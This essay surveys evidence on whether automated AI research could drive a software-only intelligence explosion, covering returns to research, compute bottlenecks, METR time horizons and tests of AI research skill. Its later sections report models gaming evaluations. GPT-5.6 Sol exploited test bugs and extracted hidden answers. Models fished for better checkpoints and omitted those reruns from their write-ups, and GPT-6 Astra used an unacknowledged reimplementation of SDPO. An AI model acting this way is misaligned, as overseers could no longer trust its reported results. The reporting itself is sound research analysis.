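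The rest of the gain appeared when they varied the scale. They compared transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older type that transformers replaced after 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend gives an advantage of about 77-fold at the compute typical of notable models in 2017, and 352-fold at 2023 scale. The 352-fold figure assumes transformers that follow an early, inferior rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Switching to the corrected rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, adds a further 3.7-fold gain.

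Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it, counted in doublings, and everything else contributed about 2.6-fold. Better data may explain part of the gap between 3,360 and 22,000.

Measured progress can therefore continue without any new ideas. Suppose a company keeps the same design, a transformer with a "mixture of experts" (only part of the network runs for each word), and trains it with more compute every year. Its efficiency would appear to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at twofold, so the growth rate by that measure would be zero. Someone tracking algorithmic efficiency could report rapid progress or none, depending on which old model they chose as the baseline.

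There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this one study. The largest model in its experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, and the 2023 figures extend the LSTM trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers spent as long tuning them as they have spent tuning transformers. The two changes still made up most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the trends by 25% either way. But they ran no experiments on data, and their analysis ends in 2023, before reasoning models.

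### Better data

The Epoch AI essay questions whether its own tenfold estimate measures progress in algorithms. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later one about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not very different. The essay concludes that much of the gain must have come from better training data, an argument it credits to Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter heavily, write synthetic text aimed at the skills they want, and spend billions of dollars on data and practice tasks.

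For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained small models with combinations of the two. At the largest scale they tried, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both together raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the period, well below the 44-fold increase expected if the two gains multiplied.

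They warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of it made very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot show. Small models may also benefit more from carefully chosen text, since they have less capacity to spare for low-quality text.

### What this means for r when chips are fixed

The table shows how much the estimated returns depend on the measure of progress. Each row divides the number of times software performance doubles in a year by the number of times research effort doubles. Every row assumes that effort grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli uses for staff at leading companies. The results are rough because the studies cover different years and staff numbers probably grew more slowly in the earlier ones.

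| Measure of software progress | Gain per year | Doubling time | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI essay's best guess, all training | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.7 |
| Training compute for a given benchmark performance (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.1 |
| Compute to run a model at a fixed score on science questions (used by Tadepalli) | 3.2-fold | 7 months | 1.4 |
| Training compute for a given accuracy at predicting text (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 1.2 |
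| Small models with both data and recipe updated (Patel and Han) | 1.57-fold | 18 months | 0.5 |
| Only changes that work equally well at any scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.09-fold | 8 years | 0.1 |

The top four rows come from a period when compute was growing rapidly, and the bottom two are attempts to remove its influence. This growth in compute is the main reason to think r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Past gains came partly from inventing new methods and partly from acquiring enough chips to get more out of old ones, and with fixed hardware only the gains from new methods would continue.

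The last row goes too far in the other direction, because it counts none of the transformer's gains as the result of research. A company whose training compute had stayed at the level typical of notable models in 2017 would still have gained about 77-fold by switching to it, missing only the later growth in the transformer's advantage. Today's companies also start with far more chips, so a new invention of this kind could help them immediately, though it could be hard to recognise if it looked unimpressive in small tests.

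Data could lower r for a different reason. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better the selection can get. Human specialists at outside firms also produce some data, and a company's headcount doesn't include them. Other data comes from large models, whose output developers often use to train smaller ones, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for 3% of its training compute, but only because the larger model had already been trained. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used for that earlier training, so it shows a huge gain in efficiency.

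However, AI systems might be unusually good at improving data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel and Han that many past improvements look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error, training models on different selections of text and seeing which does better. Progress from data may also depend less on ever-larger training runs. According to the Epoch AI essay, AI capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

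Its author concluded that a software-only explosion was less likely than they had thought, though still possible. That seems fair. Estimates of faster progress imply a higher r, but they are also the most vulnerable to confounding with compute.

### What the estimates leave out

Some omissions suggest a higher r. Most studies focus on pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and capture little of what comes afterwards. Yet according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the move to reasoning models improved performance on some benchmarks as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, although these models also cost much more to run. Other individual improvements made after pretraining were typically equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase. The pace of such gains is harder to estimate because companies publish little about how much compute they use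 after pretraining.

Nearly all the estimates also measure the cost of training a model, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on the cost of running the model. The price of reaching a given score has fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. This would imply a very high r if software had caused the whole fall, but prices also reflect cheaper hardware, companies' profit margins, and the practice of training a small model for longer so that it costs less to run, which uses more training compute. After adjusting for hardware, the estimate that Tadepalli relies on most is 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8. That is close to the older figures for training, so falling running costs are not strong evidence for a much higher r.

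A third reply concerns the quality of researchers. Chan and colleagues, like Tadepalli, doubt that having more researchers can make up for a lack of talent. If they are right, making AI systems smarter would add more to research than the standard calculation allows. Ho and Whitfill agree that the returns to intelligence could be very high, but point out that intelligence may have grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would bring r back down. Cunningham and colleagues say there is "almost no evidence" on how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, because studies of AI's effect on productivity do not report capability in a form that fits the calculation.

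### What falling returns would look like

The most direct sign of falling returns would be a rise in the research effort needed for each doubling of efficiency at constant compute. Some rise is normal, because ideas get harder to find. If effort grows steadily, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. That is about 1.65 times as much when r is 1.39 (the value in Chan and colleagues' example), twice as much when r is 1, and about 2.4 times as much when r is 0.8.

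The threshold is the point where each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last, because under full automation each doubling also roughly doubles the AI workforce. If that ratio rose from 1.6 to 1.8 and then past 2, r would be falling, and progress would accelerate less and then start to slow.

A company could measure this by setting a fixed compute budget and a fixed reference model, then checking every few months how much less compute its latest methods need to match that model. It would also have to hold experiment compute constant or adjust for its growth, and count the work of AI systems along with that of people. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates of r require companies to disclose how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. A test at one small budget would miss inventions that help only at scale, so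 the company would need to repeat the test at several sizes, including one close to its largest training runs.

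## Would a fixed stock of chips hold research back?

AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a promising idea works, and training takes chips. If a company automated its research and suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers, it would have far more ideas but the same number of chips to test them on. Many of the new researchers might have to wait for chips.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, treats limited compute as the best objection to a software-only explosion. Even if a huge workforce stopped wasting chips on badly designed experiments, a sceptic could still expect progress to slow. A company can cut out that waste only once, but ideas keep getting harder to find, so each one takes more experiments than the last.

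How much the queue matters depends on how well labour can substitute for chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this on a scale from no substitution to perfect substitution. Ho and Whitfill assumed a middling value in the calculation that cut every estimate of r to below 1.

### Substitutes, complements and ceilings

Economists often combine two inputs with a "constant-elasticity" formula:

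research effort = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other, and σ equals 1/(1 − ρ). "Constant" means σ stays the same whatever the mix of compute and labour.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what σ implies once AI systems can replace human researchers and chips are fixed:

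- **σ above 1.** Enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. An explosion requires only that r is above 1, as in the simple equation.
- **σ equal to 1.** Extra labour always helps, but doubling it less than doubles research effort. An explosion requires r × (1 − γ) to be above 1. If γ is two-thirds, r must be above 3, and Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate was 1.89.
- **σ below 1.** Research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can lift. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

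For example, if γ is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, σ is about 0.83. K and L both start at 1, so research effort also starts at 1. As labour grows with compute fixed, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, leaving only the compute term, and research effort approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(−5), which is 32. Forethought equates research effort with the pace of software progress, so progress could never run more than about 30 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers the company had.

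The table applies the same formula to other values of ρ. The pace today is 1.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI have used an estimate of 0.7 for σ in American manufacturing to argue that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

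Forethought doubts that such figures apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Most also cover short periods, and estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to make better use of whatever is abundant. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their own research in days or weeks.

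The note's preferred range for ρ is −0.2 to 0, mainly because lower values imply ceilings that seem too low for a field with so many things to optimise. This is a judgement about plausibility, not a measurement. If it is right, the shortage of chips matters most in the later stages. Across the preferred range, the pace differs by a factor of three with a thousand times the labour, and by a factor of more than 40 with a million times the labour.

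Even with a ceiling, software progress could speed up dramatically. A year at ten times today's pace would produce a decade's worth of progress. But the pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find, because extra labour could no longer compensate.

### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ for AI research, using 27 annual observations of four companies: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. For each company and year, they estimated headcount, average wage, research compute and the cost of renting chips.

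Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. Companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, as we would expect if chips and researchers are good substitutes. Research compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for each 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages, which puts σ at 2.58, well above 1.

But a given amount of compute may produce less useful research as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts "near-frontier experiments", meaning research compute divided by the compute the company uses for training. Training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips got cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their budgets to compute, which suggests that extra staff were a poor replacement for experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't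 allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

There is some reason to prefer the near-frontier version, because accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, and it shouldn't have if raw compute were the right measure. However, Whitfill and Wu had no research compute figures for most years, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every company in every year, even though this version is supposed to show how much that number matters.

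The ratio also conflicts with OpenAI's compute split. Denain and Wu report that about a tenth of the company's compute went to final training runs, which would make research compute about nine times training compute. An error in the ratio's level would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio had changed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and neither value of σ seems reliable enough to use in a forecast.

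### Must experiments grow with the frontier?

The two versions are more useful for showing what the disagreement is about. Suppose a company doubles its software efficiency without adding chips. It can now run twice as many AI researchers. If those researchers can learn what they need from models as capable as the ones they were already testing, each experiment takes half the compute, so the company can also run twice as many experiments. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and an explosion again depends on whether r is above 1.

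Now suppose an informative experiment has to use 1% of the compute in the company's largest training run. The company will use its better algorithms to train a better model on the same chips, and an informative experiment on that model will still take 1% of the run's compute. The number of experiments the company can run doesn't change, so with a σ below 1 the extra AI researchers soon run out of useful things to do.

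Forethought argues that the past decade is evidence against this second picture. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it apparently didn't.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that "small" experiments have grown. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100s (a powerful AI chip) is small next to a frontier training run, but it uses far more compute than researchers had a few years ago. Progress may have continued because these experiments kept growing. With fixed hardware they would stop growing, though so would the physical compute used in the largest run.

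### Do the best ideas show up only at scale?

Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago, thinks the most valuable ideas need the most compute. He attributes perhaps 99% of past efficiency gains to "compute-dependent" advances, which improve large models but help small ones little or even harm them. Nearly all the advances of this kind that he found were the transformer and its derivatives. If that pattern holds, AI researchers with few chips could make many small improvements and still miss the rare large ones.

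Gundlach and colleagues reached a similar figure with a different method, attributing 88% of the gains they reconstructed to two scale-dependent changes. They add that a shortage of compute could prevent researchers from discovering such methods as well as from using them. Some methods may even make small models worse and large ones better, and researchers would normally discard these after the first test.

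Josephson's own team also ran experiments, but these support his claim only weakly. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers), adding one technique at a time. They had classed two of the techniques as compute-dependent. These were sparse attention, in which each word draws on only some of the earlier words, and multi-query attention, which saves memory. Both did better in the larger model, but neither beat the baseline. Sparse attention went from 52% of the baseline's training efficiency in the smaller model to 96% in the larger one, and multi-query attention went from 67% to 93%.

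The benefit of techniques that were supposed to work equally well at any scale also differed between the two model sizes. A combination of three made the smaller model 3.5 times as efficient and the larger one only 1.8 times. Two model sizes, each trained for a fixed number of steps, can't establish a trend. Still, a researcher who had tested only the smaller model would have expected nearly twice the gain found in the larger one.

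The transformer is an awkward example for Josephson. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it made training 20 to 50 times as efficient, but they calculated this from results in the original 2017 paper, whose experiments used little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that these experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations in total, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at full capacity could do that in about 11 hours. The transformer's advantage grew much larger later, but the 2017 experiments already showed a big improvement. Sanderson and colleagues allow for this, since their label describes where an advance helps most, not where people discover it.

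Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 innovations that went into training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, and about half could have been developed on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Nine of the 36 used a negligible amount of computation, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still require many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across chips, used almost no computation but ran on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

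This is the best evidence that a lot of research could continue despite a shortage of chips, but it probably understates the compute involved. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, which leaves out failed attempts and most of the later work that confirmed the method at scale. His sample also excludes the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He didn't estimate how much each innovation contributed, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress.

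### When small experiments mislead

Researchers already use small models to predict what will happen in large ones. Chan and colleagues argue that researchers can extrapolate from very small scales, and they cite work on scaling laws, equations that relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute.

The same work also contains an example of an extrapolation going wrong. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used experiments on fairly small models to derive a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The rule was close to the best available at the sizes they tested, but it allotted too little data at larger sizes, which is why Gundlach and colleagues found a 3.7-fold gain from correcting it. Later studies traced the error to the small size of the models, to some parameters left out of the original count, and to a setting that should have varied with scale. The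 error wasted a lot of compute, but another team published the corrected rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, a little over two years later.

Other methods transfer well from small models to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with one that lacked four later improvements, and the modern version's advantage was nearly the same at every size they tested. A small experiment would therefore have correctly estimated the combined benefit of these changes at the larger sizes. But improvements of this kind made up only a small part of the total gain.

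### Getting more from the same chips

AI systems doing research might also choose better experiments. They could think longer before each one, stop unpromising runs early, and look for flaws in the code before using any chips. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in the field were as good as its best people instead of its median ones. The median answer was six times as fast. The survey was small and its question hypothetical, but it supports a fair criticism of the economic estimates of σ, which measure the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter or faster.

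Some routes to better AI, such as improving the scaffolding around a finished model, also need few large experiments. Forethought argues that a company could concentrate on whichever route depended least on compute, so a bottleneck would stop progress only if it affected every route. It is less clear that these routes lead far enough by themselves.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips, is the closest thing to a real test. According to Josephson, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 30.8 million, on more powerful chips, for a Llama 3.1 model that performed no better. DeepSeek therefore made very efficient software despite having few advanced chips. But these figures exclude the experiments that preceded the final training runs, and Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at scale.

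Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software-only explosion after accounting for the shortage of compute. It defines such an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware, so milder speed-ups should be more likely.

### The wait for a training run

Even a company with plenty of chips for experiments would have to wait for its next model to finish training. Chan and colleagues treat this wait as a separate obstacle and say there is no direct evidence on how much it would slow progress. Final training runs use only a minority of research and development compute, so a long run probably holds research back more through the delay than through the chips it ties up.

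Training time would soon matter in an explosion. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the third doubling of software takes 2.6 months, less time than a three-month training run, so the AI systems doing the research would be built with methods the company had already replaced.

Besides giving an existing model further training, companies could use more efficient algorithms to shorten each run. If training became ten times as efficient, a company could match the result of a three-month run in about nine days. But using the whole gain for speed would leave it with a model no more capable than the last. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

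### How to tell whether the bottleneck is tightening

The table lists observations that would bear directly on the question. Companies could make all of them from their own records.

| Observation | Chips are becoming less of a constraint | Chips are becoming more of a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to validate a typical idea, as a share of the company's total | Falls | Rises |
| Improvements in small models that still help at full scale | Most do, by about the predicted amount | Many shrink or disappear |
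| Smallest test that reliably predicts full-scale results | Shrinks relative to the largest run | Stays a fixed fraction of it, or grows |
| Time that ideas wait for chips | Stays short as AI labour grows | Lengthens as untested ideas pile up |
| Time from starting a training run to using the model for research | Falls along with other delays | Stays at several months while other work speeds up |

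The compute needed to validate an idea is the most direct measure, but its past trends are hard to interpret. Barnett found that the compute behind new innovations, excluding those that used a negligible amount, grew about 2.5-fold a year. Good ideas may increasingly need large experiments, or researchers may have used more chips because they had more, and could have managed with fewer. A period in which a company's AI labour grew much faster than its chips would help show which explanation is right. A count of experiments is less informative, because it rises both when experiments need less compute and when a company has more chips.

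Companies normally scale up only the ideas that looked good in a small test, so they learn how often promising ideas fail at scale but almost never learn how often unpromising ones would have succeeded. If the largest advances look mediocre at first, a company's small experiments could have an excellent success rate and still miss them. The company could check by occasionally testing a few randomly chosen rejects at a larger scale.

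To estimate σ itself, Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment like the one Ho and Whitfill propose, but with random amounts of labour as well as compute. Using AI labour instead of people could reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. Suppose they answered 1.2, 1.3 and 1.9 times as much as now. The two separate gains multiply to 1.56, which is less than the 1.9 from doubling both, so σ is below 1 under the constant-elasticity formula. If the product were greater than the joint gain, σ would be above 1. Managers may guess badly, but a company could repeat the questions every few months at almost no cost.

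## Can AI systems do AI research yet?

AI systems can now do most of the engineering in AI research, and they beat skilled people at some well-defined experiments. They are much weaker at open-ended projects. Epoch AI tested whether AI systems could invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and the systems fell far short.

### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, introduced the best-known measure of these skills, the 50% time horizon. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research-engineering tasks, then ran AI agents on the same tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The hour measures how hard the task is, and the model may need only minutes to do it.

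To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can take this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

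The first five rows of the table come from the newsletter Import AI (2026). The last two come from Anthropic and METR.

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counts cheating |

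From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks, gave the same long-run figure. The horizon has grown faster among recent models. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revised data, puts the doubling time at four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone.

Some of the earlier growth in time horizons may be an artefact of how they are measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours,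 although both are tenfold gains. The best models moved through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so progress in those years looks faster than it was. This doesn't explain the growth from 40 minutes to 12 hours since then, because difficulty rises steadily with task length in that range.

The latest figures are also in some doubt. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, had returned to its older, slower trend after OpenAI's o3 model, while the 50% horizon had not. Noise in the newest 50% estimates could explain the difference. The 80% figure may matter more for automation, since someone has to find and fix the failures.

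### Running out of long tasks

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which Claude Opus 4.6 would fail half the time. Cotra says METR's set of tasks is nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already succeed at most of it. The set contains few very long tasks, and METR had to guess how long a person would take for many of those. Once a model passes nearly everything, METR has to extrapolate beyond its data to find the length at which the model would fail half the time.

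In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought that prediction was much too conservative.

Cheating made the next measurement even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these numbers robust.

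In November 2026, METR published its attempt to fix the problem, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of the models' abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

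Real work is also messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, which infers horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than from METR's tasks.

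A single number also doesn't show which parts of research AI can do. It helps to look separately at engineering, running experiments someone else has specified, choosing what to try, and inventing methods.

### Engineering

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. Anthropic reports that models' scores rose from the low single digits to near-perfect in two years. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

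In a harder test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to carry out entire research projects. The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. The only technical fault they couldn't resolve was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question beforehand about how the agents would handle errors had expected them to get stuck on ones they couldn't fix.

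Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

### Running experiments that someone else has specified

Anthropic gives every model it releases the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and tries to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about three times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a speed-up of about 52 times. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

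The series is valuable because the task has stayed the same, but a 52-fold gain here does not mean a 52-fold gain in a frontier training run. The starting code must have been quite inefficient if a person can make it four times as fast within a day, whereas companies have already put a lot of work into their own training code. Anthropic also doesn't say how far a researcher would get in a month.

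PostTrainBench tests work closer to what makes models more capable. An agent has a fixed amount of time to improve a small language model's performance on question-answering tests by post-training it, which means training it further after it has learned to predict text. A program scores the result, so the agent has an exact target.

OpenAI has tried this kind of work on a real product. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model autonomously post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from only a loosely specified prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's technical document on the models, doesn't mention it. This is a small version of the feedback loop, but Sol helped build a weaker model than itself.

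### Choosing what to try

Anthropic also looked at 129 moments in which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, the improvement over five months is more informative than the scores themselves, which don't show that the models have better judgement than the researchers.

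The strongest result for AI in this area is Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher, published in April 2026. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared findings, reached 97%.

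The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a follow-up in which agents looked for training methods to correct faults such as deception. Their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

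Kirgis and colleagues found that agents' judgement was much weaker when they had no score to show how well they were doing. They asked agents to answer the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and whether developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model designed for tables has changed in character.

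The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 of credit for running the model, plus computing power for experiments and full internet access. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both, giving one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents began well, and both authors said the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents dropped these hypotheses after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Neither agent spent even half of its credit for running the model.

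The agents also had warning that their papers were poor. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human reviewers made later, and their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such reviews to train agents, which might fix part of the problem quickly. But the only evidence is two bad papers, so no one can tell whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or reject everything.

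Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

They plan further tests with Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which do better on benchmarks but have not obviously overcome the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

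### Inventing methods

Epoch AI also ran the most direct test of invention, InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to find a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access.

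Sol achieved 15% of the gain that SDPO had produced, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much slower its method made training. This small improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models exaggerated their results. They reran almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up left out these repeated runs, and Fable 5's gave them only a brief mention. This makes automation less valuable to a company, because people have to check every result.

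By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models had come out. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 appeared to have memorised details of SDPO from their training data, so they no longer had to come up with the idea themselves. Astra got the highest score, using a partial reimplementation of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper, so the models struggled partly with implementing an idea, not only with coming up with one.

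This was a single, demanding task. Owen and Bye compared the agents with a successful human project, but many human projects fail. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same starting point and computing resources, and count their failures too.

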